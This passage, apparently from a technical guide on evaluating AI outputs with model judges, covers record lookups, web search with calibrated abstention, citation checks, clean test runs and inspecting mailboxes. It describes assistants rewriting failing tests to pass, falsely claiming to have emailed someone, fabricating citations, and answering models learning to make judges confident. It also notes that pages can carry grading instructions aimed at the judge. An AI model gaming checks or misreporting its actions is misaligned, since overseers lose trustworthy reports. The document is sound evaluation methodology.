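When the record was complete, the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple program that looked up each document in the record would have caught all 48, so this result shows little about the judges. The researchers then deleted 24 of the 48 replacements from the record, which made the documents they had replaced appear to be still in force. Only a judge that read the two documents and did not rely on the record alone could catch these faults.

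Each cell below shows how many of these 24 faults the judge caught, then how many of the 48 decoys it wrongly flagged.

| Judge | No record | Record line "in force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", labelled an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 / 6 | 1 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 18 / 4 | 22 / 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 / 8 | 9 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 24 / 10 | 23 / 8 |
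| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 / 9 | 9 / 4 | 11 / 5 | 17 / 9 | 17 / 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 5 / 1 |

Every judge caught fewer faults with the incomplete record than with no record at all. The judges passed almost all the missed answers without comment, so a developer reading those verdicts would see no sign of a conflict. The researchers repeated the test with a second random set of 24 deletions, half of them new. Again, every judge missed some faults it had caught without the record and caught no additional ones.

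The false wording of the record line can't fully explain the loss, because catches stayed well below the level without a record even when the line was worded "No replacement recorded," which is true of the incomplete record. The judges may have trusted an official-looking lookup, which is reasonable when nothing suggests that it has gaps.

The verdict format partly explains why the judges failed to report faults, at least for Gemini. When Shah and colleagues added "the record conflicts with the evidence" to the list of possible reasons, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 faults. GPT-5.5 chose it twice, Gemma three times and Claude never.

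### What a warning restores and what it costs

Warning the judge that the record was incomplete brought Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude back to within one catch of their results without a record. Gemma recovered only 5 of the 13 catches it had lost. The improvement was statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5, but not for Claude after correction for multiple comparisons, partly because Claude had lost only 8 catches.

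The false alarms also came back after the warning. The record was correct about every decoy, so a judge that weighed it against the documents case by case would have had no reason to flag more decoys. The judges seem to have stopped relying on the record and gone back to judging by how similar the documents looked. When they had no record, every decoy they flagged had almost the same title as the newer document. Some of those decoys were older versions of a protocol, and a reader might reasonably prefer the newer version.

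Whether a warning is worthwhile depends on how much is missing from the record. With the warning, GPT-5.5 caught the outdated citation in 14 more of the 24 cases where the record lacked the replacement, but it also raised false alarms on 8 more of the 48 decoys. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warning helps overall only when there are fewer than 3.5 decoy-like answers for each outdated citation that the record misses. Half the replacements were missing in this experiment. A nearly complete record would miss few outdated citations, so the warning could easily cause more mistakes than it prevents.

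Relying on similarity could also work less well for laws and contracts. A finance act that changes a VAT rate may look nothing like the act it amends, whereas RFCs often repeat the title of the document they replace, as RFC 6342 does. When the RFC titles differed, Claude caught only 7 of 15 replacements without a record, and Gemma caught 2.

The experiment used one collection of documents, and the judges saw only abstracts. The researchers also deleted entries at random, while real records are more likely to lack recent changes or changes from a particular source. The sizes of the drops may therefore differ for other records, but a developer can run the same comparison with their own judge and documents.

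### Testing whether a judge uses its evidence

An auditor can adapt this method to C5. The test below uses the old wording, "The VAT rate is correct", because the new wording contains the answer.

| Type | Rate in the reply | Tax falls due | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 21% | October 2026 | Fail |
| Control | 23% | October 2026 | Pass |
| Date control | 21% | January 2021 | Pass |
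| Decoy | 23%, with a newer act attached that leaves the standard rate alone | October 2026 | Pass |

The judge grades all four cases without evidence, then with section 46, and then with both section 46 and the company's incomplete table of rates. It must quote the passage it relied on, and a fail verdict counts as catching the fault only if the judge gives the correct rate and the date it took effect. If the judge catches the fault with section 46 alone but misses it when the table is added, it is following the table, and its verdicts on C5 will be no more accurate than the table.

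The judge may have remembered the rate, so a correct verdict with section 46 attached doesn't prove that it used the section. The auditor can test this by changing 23 per cent to 24 per cent in a copy of the section and having the judge grade the control again with that copy attached. The judge will now fail the reply if it uses the document and pass it if it relies on memory. The altered copy must stay out of the real grading.

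One fact isn't enough for a test, and running the same case 20 times still tests only one fact. Shah and colleagues count each replacement once, however many times they call the judge. If the evidence made no difference, a changed verdict would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the probability that n changes all go the same way would be

2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

If changes in either direction are equally likely, the probability that all of them go the same way by chance is 6.25% for five changes and 3.1% for six. An auditor who wants to stay below the usual 5% threshold therefore needs at least six facts on which the verdict changes, all in the same direction. Since many verdicts won't change, the test should start with two or three dozen facts.

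## Letting the judge search for facts

A rubric author can't write every fact into a criterion in advance. For example, they don't know which accounting software a response will recommend, so they can't include its price. The alternative is to keep the criterion general and let the judge look up what the response claims.

### From a claim to a verdict

Suppose a judge with a search engine grades the old wording of C5, "The VAT rate is correct", for invoices whose tax falls due in October 2026. The first search result is a 2010 accountant's guide that gives the standard rate as 21%.

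| Step | What the judge should produce for C5 |
|---|---|
| Extract the claim | Ireland's standard rate is 21% |
| Make it self-contained | Ireland's standard VAT rate for tax falling due in October 2026 is 21% |
| Write a query | Ireland standard VAT rate October 2026 |
| Select evidence | Section 46 of the Act, as amended to July 2026; set the 2010 guide aside |
| Decide | The evidence contradicts the claim, so the reply fails |
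| Record the source | The section, its version, the sentence that sets 23 per cent, and the date of the search |

The reply's sentence about invoice.py makes one claim about Ireland's rate and another that the file now uses 21%. The judge should search only for the first. A search can't show what the file contains, so the judge should leave the second claim to someone who can open it.

If the extraction step misses a claim, nobody checks it, so the mistake is hard to notice later. *GANDR* (2026) describes a system that audits legal answers claim by claim, and compares its verdicts on 148 claims with those of two annotators trained in law. The system flagged 87.5% of the claims that the annotators questioned, and the annotators agreed with about 80% of its flags. But they worked from the system's list of claims, so the 87.5% excludes any claims the system failed to extract.

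The query leaves out the 21% because a search for "Ireland VAT 21%" would favour pages that contain the wrong number. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) likewise searches with the user's question rather than the answer under review.

If the search had returned only the 2010 guide, the judge should have concluded that the evidence doesn't settle the claim. A judge that ignored the guide's date would pass the reply. That false pass would be more convincing than one from memory, because it would cite a source.

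The judge's instructions have to cover claims that the evidence doesn't settle. Badshah and colleagues tell their judge to "use your best judgment" when the search results are inconclusive, which leaves it to rely on its memory. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) is stricter about clinical claims that quote a medical guideline. Its judge may use only the quotation as evidence, and if it can't choose between two verdicts, it must pick the one that gives the claim less credit.

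### Three questions about a citation

When a reply cites a source, the judge can check whether the source exists, whether it contains the claim, and whether the claim is true. A reply can pass one check and fail another, as these invented citations for the VAT rate show.

| Rate in the reply and source cited | Does the source exist? | Does it say so? | Is the rate right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23%, citing an invented Revenue leaflet | No | – | Yes |
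| 23%, citing a real page that covers only exempt goods | Yes | No | Yes |
| 21%, citing the accountant's guide from 2010 | Yes | Only for 2010 | No |
| 21%, citing a 2026 blog post that got the rate wrong | Yes | Yes | No |

A criterion should make clear whether the judge must check that a source exists, that it supports the claim, or that the claim is true. "Every reference is a real publication" requires the first check, "each cited source supports its sentence" requires the first two, and "the rate is correct" requires only the third, whether or not the response cites a source.

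Automatic lookups often misjudge whether a cited source exists. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that automatic verification agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish nonexistent sources from ones missing from its databases. A model that could search the web and open pages therefore reviewed the 31,980 citations that the automatic step had marked as fabricated or unverifiable. It classified a citation to a real work with the wrong year as real, but one that paired a real title with another work's authors as fabricated. Nobody rechecked the citations that the automatic step had accepted as real. That shortcut had worked on earlier data but failed on this set.

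Whether a source supports a claim is harder to judge, because a passage can be relevant to a claim without fully supporting it. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 198 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, but one goes further than the passage supports. It may state the point with more certainty, widen its scope, give a more specific number or apply the passage to a different time.

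Four model judges, given an ordinary prompt about whether a passage supported a claim, failed to score the accurate claim above the exaggerated one in 47.2% of pairs. Simple measures of how many words or names the claim shared with the passage failed in only 33–36%. When the prompt explicitly asked how strong a claim the passage could justify, the judges failed in 24.5%. A tie presumably counts as a failure, so the judges may have preferred the exaggerated claim less often than these rates suggest. The pairs were designed as a stress test, so they don't show how often ordinary cited claims go beyond their sources.

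The judge prompt in *Verifiable by Construction* distinguishes a claim that overstates a point in the quotation from one that adds a point the quotation doesn't mention. Citing the 2010 guide for today's rate would be an overstatement, because the guide gives a rate, but only for its own time.

Taking a majority vote among several judges may not help. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) finds that judges disagree about whether a source supports a claim because each uses its own threshold, and argues that a vote still gives no correct answer to check against. Expert labels provide that answer. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) scores Chinese legal citations separately for existence, fidelity to the source and applicability. Its judge's labels agreed with an expert's with a kappa of 0.82, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect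 agreement.

A judge that confirms the first two points still hasn't shown that the claim is true. To show this, the judge needs a source that the reply didn't cite, as in the search for section 46.

### A tree of small checks

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) applies such checks to long answers from systems that search the web. Its 130 tasks include finding furniture within a budget, where products and prices change too often for a fixed answer key. Each task has its own tree-shaped rubric, with 50 nodes on average and 603 in the largest.

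The lowest nodes are yes-or-no checks. A model called the Extractor pulls names, prices and links out of the answer, and another called the Verifier decides whether each check passes. Some checks need only the answer's text. For others, a program opens the cited page, and the Verifier compares the statement with the page's text and a screenshot.

Each parent node's score is then calculated from its children's scores. The parent gets 0 if any critical child scores below 1. Otherwise it gets the average score of its non-critical children, or 1 if it has none. In the furniture task, the budget is critical and the five pieces of furniture are not, so an answer with four suitable pieces scores 4/5 if it stays within budget and 0 if it doesn't. If C5 were critical in the VAT rubric, the wrong rate would reduce the whole score to 0.

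Some checks depend on earlier ones. If a task asks for a paper and its first author's email address, the judge checks the address only if the answer names the right paper. This avoids some pointless lookups.

A person who hadn't helped build the judges repeated 720 of these checks, taken from two answers to each of 15 tasks. The person and the judges agreed on 685, or 95.1%. One of the developers and that person then reviewed the 35 disagreements together and attributed 27 to human error. Of the other eight, three were mistakes by the Verifier, four involved text hidden in collapsed parts of a page, and one came from two sources that gave different years. *Mind2Web 2* leaves out the last case, counts the other seven as errors, and reports a correctness rate of 99.03%.

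The 95.1% is the safer figure to compare with other judges. A developer of the system took part in the review that raised it to 99%, and nobody reviewed the 685 agreements, where both sides could have made the same mistake. People also spent more than 1,000 hours writing the tasks and grading scripts, including two rounds of corrections to each script, so judges may not do as well with a rubric that a model writes in seconds.

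The source checks are also narrower than C5. In the case of the conflicting years, one supporting source was enough to pass. Under that rule, a reply could support 21% with the mistaken blog post even if it also cited the Act.

### Searching only when the judge is unsure

An earlier fact checker, SAFE (2024), used a model with web search to verify individual facts in long answers. Badshah and colleagues point out that such systems come with no guarantee about how often their verdicts are right. Their method aims to provide that guarantee and to skip the search when the judge is already confident.

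The judge first marks an answer true or false from memory. If p is the probability it gives to "true", its uncertainty is

U = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This is highest, at 0.69, when p is 0.5. It falls to 0.67 when p is 0.6 and to 0.20 when p is 0.95. It is also 0.20 when p is 0.05, because a judge can be as sure of a fail as of a pass.

The method compares the uncertainty with two thresholds.

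1. If the uncertainty from memory, U₁, is at most t₁, accept the verdict.
2. Otherwise, search the web, add the top three results to the prompt and have the judge decide again. If its new uncertainty, U₂, is at most t₂, accept the new verdict.
3. Otherwise, abstain and leave the case to a person.

To choose the thresholds, a developer needs a calibration set of answers already known to be right or wrong. The judge grades each answer once with search and once without. For each possible pair of thresholds, the developer counts how many verdicts the method would accept (m) and how many of those are wrong (w).

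The observed error rate w/m might be low by luck, so the method uses a cautious upper limit, the Clopper–Pearson bound. This is the error rate R at which the chance of seeing w or fewer errors in m verdicts would be 5%. If the developer tolerates a 20% error rate, a pair with 28 errors in 200 accepted verdicts qualifies, because its observed rate is 14% and its bound is about 18.7%. A pair with 34 errors in 200 doesn't qualify, because its observed rate is 17% but its bound is about 22%. Among qualifying pairs, the method picks the one with the most accepted verdicts.

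Strict limits need a lot of evidence. Even with no errors at all, the bound is the R for which

(1 − R)ᵐ = 0.05,

so it takes 59 faultless verdicts to get below 5%.

Badshah and colleagues tried this on 2,000 questions from each of four public question sets, with two models answering and four small judges grading. They repeated each test 100 times, calibrating on a random half of the questions and measuring errors on the other half. The average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed within the chosen limit in all 32 combinations. The table shows the results when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers. "No verdict" is the share of answers on which the judge abstained.

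| Question set | Error rate, 10% limit | No verdict, 10% limit | Error rate, 20% limit | No verdict, 20% limit | No verdict without search, 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 8% | 37% | 16% | 0% | 41% |
| PopQA | 9% | 13% | 12% | 0% | 97% |
| NQ-Open | 5% | 98% | 18% | 18% | 93% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 96% | 18% | 26% | 95% |

Search made a large difference when up to 20% of the judge's verdicts could be wrong, but that is a high error rate for a grader. With a 5% limit, this judge gave a verdict on 12% of the TriviaQA answers and almost none of the others. Training an add-on to predict the judge's mistakes helped in some cases, raising the share of PopQA answers with a verdict at the 5% limit to 71%.

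Part of the benefit came from changing the prompt. When Badshah and colleagues ran the search prompt without search results, the share of HotpotQA answers with a verdict at the 20% limit rose from 5% to 57%. Adding real results raised it to 74%. But the evidence clearly improved accuracy. Across all the judges and question sets, verdicts with search were right more often than verdicts from memory, and this judge's accuracy on PopQA rose from 44% to 88%.

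### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that, for thresholds fixed in advance, the bound computed from a random calibration set will be at least as high as the true error rate 95% of the time. If the bound is within the developer's limit, the developer can be confident that the error rate among accepted verdicts is too. The guarantee covers accepted verdicts as a group, so it doesn't limit false passes separately or make any single verdict on C5 reliable.

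However, the method chooses its thresholds by trying many pairs and keeping the most permissive one that qualifies, so that pair may qualify partly by luck. A strict version corrects for this by dividing the 5% by the number of pairs tried, which can approach a million with 1,000 calibration answers. In the table's setting, with a 20% limit, the correction raises abstentions from 0% to 7% on TriviaQA, from 18% to 95% on NQ-Open and from 26% to 70% on HotpotQA. Badshah and colleagues use the looser version for their main results because its measured error rates stayed within the limits. They consider the correction far too cautious, since neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same answers. Still, the guarantee is proven only for the strict version when thresholds are chosen this way.

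The proof also assumes that the calibration answers and the new answers are independent draws from the same source, and that the same input always leads to the same evidence and the same verdict. Changing the task, the judge or the answering model therefore requires a new calibration. This is awkward in reinforcement learning, where every training step changes the answering model. That model may also learn to write answers that make the judge confident, so a calibration from before training could mislead a developer who still relies on it.

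The calibration labels must also be correct. In the main experiments, another model produced these labels by comparing each answer with a reference answer, so the measured errors are disagreements with that model's labels.

The method can also fail on C5, because it searches only when the judge's uncertainty is high, and a judge that has learned an outdated fact may have low uncertainty about it. One judge wrote from memory that the flag of Chad "is indeed a single solid green rectangle", and corrected itself only after reading search results. If its uncertainty had been below t₁, the method would have accepted the wrong verdict without searching. For facts that change, such as tax rates and prices, the developer can set t₁ so low that the judge always searches. Neither threshold helps with C4, because the finance team's inbox is not on the web.

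### Why searches still end in wrong verdicts

Badshah and colleagues sort the remaining errors into four kinds, without saying how common each is. The VAT examples are invented.

| Kind of failure | How it could happen with C5 |
|---|---|
| Off-topic retrieval | The query omits Ireland and returns the British rate |
| Insufficient evidence | The search result shows the start of section 46 but cuts off before the rate |
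| Faulty reasoning over good evidence | The Act says "23 per cent", and the judge fails a reply that says 0.23 because the wording differs |
| Disagreement over whether an answer matches | The judge passes 0.23, but the calibration label calls it wrong because the answer key says 23% |

The fourth kind may not be the judge's mistake, and a developer who treats it as one could train a good judge to be worse.

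In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge errs after the search has succeeded. They used a small open model as the judge and had it check 293 claims against collections that contained little besides the relevant evidence. A single search gave the judge a complete set of evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The judge was still right on only 81.0%, 74.2% and 65.0% of the claims in the three datasets. Calling every claim false would have scored 66% on the third.

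In 34 cases, the system answered "not enough information" about a claim that the evidence settled. The judge had the complete evidence in 33 of these cases. It abstained in 15 of those 33, and in the other 18 it reached a verdict that the system's safety rules overturned.

One of those rules requires a passage that backs the verdict. In one case, the judge read that Labor Day honours workers' contributions and correctly reasoned that this refuted a claim to the contrary, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, the rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". A developer who saw only that final answer might have paid for a better search engine, even though the judge already had the evidence it needed.

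Finding the evidence becomes a problem in a larger collection. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small collections with all of Wikipedia or with thousands of archived web pages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. They had used all 293 claims while developing the system, so the exact figures may not hold for new claims. An auditor can check whether missing evidence caused a judge's errors by putting the right passage in each prompt by hand and grading those cases again. More searching won't fix the verdicts that are still wrong.

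### What a search costs

More elaborate searches cost more but don't reliably improve the verdicts. This table shows results from the small collections. It lists the changes in accuracy compared with a single search, in percentage points, on FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC in that order.

| Way of searching | Model calls per claim | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 1.0–1.1 | – |
| Search again if the model reports a gap | 2.1–2.5 | 0.0, −5.4, 0.0 |
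| List up to three questions and search for each | 4.4–4.6 | 0.0, −4.3, −1.0 |
| Let the model choose its own searches | 4.3–7.2 | −1.0, −7.5, 0.0 |
| Use each answer to write the next query | 7.9–9.8 | −14.0, −22.6, −20.0 |

One search already found nearly everything in these collections, so extra searches could add little. There was more left to find in the full collections, but none of the three methods that Pavlíček and colleagues tried there made up for the lost accuracy. In a later run on steadier hardware settings, searching again after a reported gap gained one to four points. The model's small size may partly explain the weak results, since it often repeated searches it had already made. In tests by Badshah and colleagues, reading six or nine results worked no better than reading three.

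Searching also makes verdicts harder to reproduce. Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches about three months later and found that many of the top three results had changed. The average overlap (shared pages divided by all distinct pages in the two lists) was 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA. The error rates still stayed within their limits. That is reassuring for trivia, where new pages mostly repeat the same facts, but less so for facts that might have changed between searches, such as a tax rate.

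Saving the pages solves only part of this. Pavlíček and colleagues sent the judge the same 293 requests twice at temperature zero, and 20 verdicts changed. To make a score reproducible, a developer has to store the verdict as well as the evidence.

Searching the web also exposes the judge to poor sources. For the question about an all-green flag, the three results came from Wikipedia, Facebook and Reddit, and the Facebook post was about the flags of Ireland and Ivory Coast. The Wikipedia result described Libya's green flag in the past tense because Libya replaced it in 2011, but the benchmark still gives Libya as the correct answer. A page can also contain instructions to a model on how to grade. A list of acceptable sources reduces these risks. For C5, it could contain just the Act and Revenue's current rates. The developer should check that the list of rates is complete, because the judges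 that Shah and colleagues tested caught fewer outdated citations with an incomplete record than with none.

Many replies depend on the same fact, so the judge needs to look it up only once. If a developer samples six replies to the VAT task at each of 100 training steps, the judge grades C5 on 600 replies, but one search and a saved copy of section 46 are enough for all of them. For software recommendations, the developer can save each product's price and search only when a reply names a new product. Each saved fact needs an expiry date so that the judge doesn't rely on outdated information.

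## Running code and checking claimed actions

A program, a person or a judge with the right tools can run the test suite to see whether the code passes (C3) and look at the mail to see whether the assistant emailed the finance team (C4). A web search can't show either. But the evidence comes in several stages, and a later stage can contradict an earlier one.

### Running the tests

The following procedure settles C3.

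1. Copy the repository exactly as the assistant left it.
2. Put the copy on a clean machine with fixed versions of the programming language and its libraries.
3. Restore the original test files, in case the assistant edited or deleted any.
4. Run the tests with a time limit and save the output.
5. Pass C3 only if the output shows that all 42 tests ran and passed.

Skipping any of these steps can produce a false pass.

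| What looks like a pass | What a clean run could reveal |
|---|---|
| The trace shows 42 passing tests | The assistant edited invoice.py afterwards and broke something |
| The tests pass on the assistant's machine | The code needs a file that exists only on that machine |
| The output ends without an error | The test program skipped five tests |
| All the tests in the folder pass | The assistant had rewritten a failing test to suit its code |

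Good code can also fail tests in a clean run. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) mentions tests that fail only because of the operating system or the version of Python. To catch these, the developer can first run the tests on the original code in the same environment.

This earlier run also shows whether the tests are related to the bug. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug fixes from open-source Python projects, uses some tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, and others that should pass both times. If all 42 invoice tests passed before the assistant changed anything, then passing again shows only that the assistant didn't break what they check.

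Running the tests shows whether the code passes, but not whether the assistant ran them itself. It could have written "All 42 tests pass" as a guess and been right. If a rubric requires the assistant to test its work before replying, the judge also needs the trace of its actions.

### Sorting items by the evidence they need

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) builds this distinction into its rubrics. In this benchmark, AI agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch. An author of each paper helped write its rubric, and the rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items in total. Each item is one of three types, and its type determines which files the judge sees.

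| Type | Example | Files the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Code development | The agent has written code to generate a model's predictions on a test set | Documentation, source code, run script |
| Execution | The evaluation ran on every configuration and recorded the scores | The same files, plus the log of the run |
| Result match | The recorded scores show that removing one component makes the method worse | Documentation, run script, log and output files, but no source code |

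The agent must supply a script that runs everything, or it gets zero on every execution and result item. When the agent finishes, Starace and colleagues copy its work to a fresh machine and run the script there. The fresh run helps separate results that the code produces from numbers that the agent typed into a file. However, a program could still write out a stored number when it runs. A judge grading a result item might miss this because it doesn't see the source code, so the code items are still useful.

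Starace and colleagues also offer a cheaper version that grades only the code items, without running anything. With the same agent design, OpenAI's o1 model scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full one. Its scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, so reading the code gives at best a rough idea of whether it reproduces the results.

Running the code doesn't remove the need for a competent judge. Starace and colleagues compared the verdicts of their chosen judge, o3-mini, with human grades on attempts at five papers, and it reached an F1 of 0.83. Grading an attempt with o3-mini cost about $66, while a human expert needed tens of hours. Newer models may read logs better, but somebody should still check a sample of their verdicts.

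### When the tests are wrong

As C5 shows, code can pass every test and still be wrong. A developer can look for gaps in the tests by deliberately breaking the code. If they change the rate in invoice.py to 99% and the 42 tests still pass, none of those tests checks the rate.

The developer could then add a test that checks that a net price of €100 becomes €123. Like a fact written into a criterion, this figure has to be right and up to date, because a test that checked for €121 would reject correct code.

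Careful reviewers can miss tests that reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each candidate. OpenAI later audited 138 of them, choosing problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any faults they found. Of the audited problems, 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

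| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand a detail that the task doesn't mention | 35.5% | The tests look for a function called get_annotation, but the task doesn't give that name |
| The tests check behaviour that the task doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The tests cover three bugs, but the task describes only one |
| Other | 5.1% | – |

OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. The 362 problems outside the audit may also have flaws. Selecting problems this way is good for finding tests that reject correct code, but it is likely to miss tests that accept wrong code, as the 42 invoice tests do.

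A model may pass a flawed test because it has seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks rated almost impossible in the audit. In one, the tests required a parameter that wasn't clearly specified in the task, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. According to NeuronFeed, a news site, OpenAI later found that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks also had serious flaws.

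When plausible code fails a test, the auditor should read the test alongside the task. If the task never asked for what the test checks, the response still fails C3 as worded, because the code doesn't pass the suite. But it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the code is wrong, or to train an assistant as if it were.

### Judges that write their own checks

Many tasks come without tests, but a judge with a code interpreter can write some. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge called TIR-Judge to do this. In step k, the judge writes some reasoning rₖ and a program cₖ, and a Python interpreter returns the output oₖ. The record so far then grows to

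sₖ = sₖ₋₁ + (rₖ, cₖ, oₖ),

and the judge reads all of it before the next step. It can run code up to three times before giving a verdict.

The reward in training is

R = C × (0.1 + 0.9V).

C is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it isn't. V is 1 if the judge kept to the required format and any code it ran finished without errors and within the limit on runs. A correct verdict earns only 0.1 if the code crashed, and a wrong verdict earns nothing however good the code was. On questions about safety or general helpfulness, the judge gets the full reward only if it doesn't use the interpreter, which discourages it from writing pointless programs.

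The table shows how often judges based on the same small model, Qwen3-8B, picked the better of two replies. TIR-Judge here is the version that was trained without examples from a stronger model.

| Test | No interpreter | Interpreter added, no training | TIR-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a correct answer (PPE Correctness) | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% |
| Instruction following (IFBench) | 61.3% | 52.5% | 68.9% |
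| Code (CodeJudgeBench) | 60.8% | 54.9% | 69.3% |
| General mix (RewardBench) | 87.0% | 86.2% | 89.1% |

Adding the interpreter without training did not help, and it lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points on instruction following and code. A developer who gives a small judge a tool should therefore test whether the judge can use it. Larger models may not need the training.

The last column combines the effects of training and the interpreter. To separate them, Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data with code execution turned off. TIR-Judge did better than this text-only judge on reasoning and instruction following, but slightly worse on chat and safety. It outperformed other small judges trained to reason in text by up to 7.7 points when choosing between two replies and by up to 6.4 when scoring replies one at a time.

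It was much weaker on facts, scoring 64.8% on the factuality part of another benchmark, RewardBench 2, where Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7%. Their averages over the whole benchmark were only three points apart. A program can count letters, as in the earlier letter p example, but it can't work out Ireland's VAT rate.

In all these tests, the judge saw only the task and the replies. The gains therefore came from items that could be decided from that text, where the judge had been miscounting or miscalculating. For C3, the developer would also have to give the judge's code access to the repository.

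### From the claim to the mailbox

For C4, the judge has to compare the assistant's claim with the trace, and the trace with the state of the mail system. The trace must come from the software that runs the assistant, because a log the assistant wrote itself is not independent evidence for its claim.

| Evidence | What it shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reply | The assistant says that it emailed the finance team | It never tried |
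| The call in the trace | The assistant asked the mail tool to send a message | The tool rejected it, or saved it as a draft |
| The tool's response in the trace | The tool reported no error | The message never left, as on Tuesday |
| The sent-mail folder | A message went out | It bounced, or went to an old address |
| The finance team's inbox | The message arrived | Nobody has read it |

Whoever writes the criterion has to decide which row of this table counts as "emailed". If it means only that the assistant sent the message, the sent-mail folder is enough evidence. But the user wanted the finance team to know about the correction, so the criterion might reasonably require the message to arrive.

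The developer should also save a list of the sent messages before the assistant begins, then look for a new message afterwards. That message should be addressed to the finance team and mention the VAT correction. Without the earlier list, a judge could give the assistant credit for a message that a colleague sent last week.

A missing call in the trace doesn't prove that no email went out, because the assistant could have sent it from a script. The judge should check the sent-mail folder whether or not the trace shows a call.

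The trace can still help explain a failure. On Tuesday, the assistant called the mail tool and saw no error, so it had some reason to believe that the email had gone out. Another assistant might make the same claim without calling the tool. Both fail C4, but only the second made up the action. If a developer deducts extra marks for false claims, as suggested earlier, it makes sense to do so only when the trace shows no grounds for the claim. Otherwise, training would penalize the assistant for a fault in the mail server.

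A well-formed tool call is weak evidence that the assistant attempted the right action, let alone completed it. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha et al., 2026) tested judges on plans of tool calls that five models wrote for 3,808 tasks. A program scored each plan by comparing its tools, their order and their argument names with those in a reference plan. It didn't compare argument values, so a plan to email the wrong department could get full marks.

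On the hardest requests, six judges of different sizes all scored between 77% and 82% for alignment with the program when they didn't have the reference plan. Alignment gives credit for near misses, so these scores aren't the share of correct verdicts. The test also involved no real effects, and a judge with a perfect score could still pass Tuesday's reply.

### Judges that can inspect the environment

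You and colleagues describe judges that query a system's state to check effects such as file changes. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this access helps by having the same models judge recorded agent runs with and without tools. They collected 516 runs on 155 tasks that involved searching the web, managing files and databases, or using office software.

For files, databases and office software, Shi and colleagues repeated the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final state so the judge could inspect it. This works in an isolated copy, but with a live mail server it would send the email again, so a developer checking C4 should instead save the state left by the original run.

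Tools raised the overall F1 score from 59.0% to 72.4% for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5% to 77.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1% without tools, above GPT-5 mini with them, which is an exception to Shi and colleagues' claim that their judges with tools consistently beat the best judges without them. A strong model that reads the trace carefully can therefore do better than a weaker one that can look at the files.

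F1 also doesn't show which mistakes remain. The next table gives DeepSeek's error rates as a judge, without tools before the arrow and with tools after it. For web search, the rates are per item in an answer, not per run.

| Area | Failures that the judge passed | Successes that the judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 50% → 49% | 30% → 9% |
| Postgres databases | 70% → 57% | 11% → 6% |
| Spreadsheets | 33% → 19% | 28% → 21% |
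| Text documents | 39% → 28% | 25% → 17% |
| Presentations | 11% → 11% | 54% → 21% |
| Search needing many steps | 21% → 36% | 49% → 17% |
| Search for long lists | 44% → 41% | 30% → 17% |

Access to the environment mostly stopped the judge from failing good work. On file tasks, the judge still passed half of the failed runs, and on many-step searches it passed more failures than it did without access. This would be a serious problem for C4, which is meant to catch emails that were never sent. On spreadsheets, however, tools cut the share of failures that GPT-5 mini wrongly passed from 37% to 9%.

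The published error rates imply that 58 of the 129 file runs succeeded. A judge that passed every run would then have an F1 of 62%, slightly higher than either model's score on these tasks without tools. DeepSeek's balanced accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.71 with tools, a real improvement that still leaves many errors.

Most of those errors came after the judge had found the evidence. On file tasks, DeepSeek misread a tool's output in about 56% of its mistakes and reasoned badly from correct evidence in 37%. It used the wrong tool or none in only about 7%.

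In one case, the agent had to find a certain mathematics paper and rename it answer.html. It read 51 papers but renamed none of them. The judge searched for answer.html and reported that it didn't exist, but the recorded verdict was a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge reached its token limit or that their program picked up the wrong part of its output. A developer can catch this kind of error by comparing each recorded verdict with the judge's explanation.

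Another task asked the agent to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder. The agent left one copy of each file behind. The judge found the remaining copies, considered whether "all files" included them, and accepted the agent's interpretation, which was wrong according to the official answer. The judge needed a clearer criterion, such as "No copy of a duplicated file remains outside the duplicates folder", rather than more tools.

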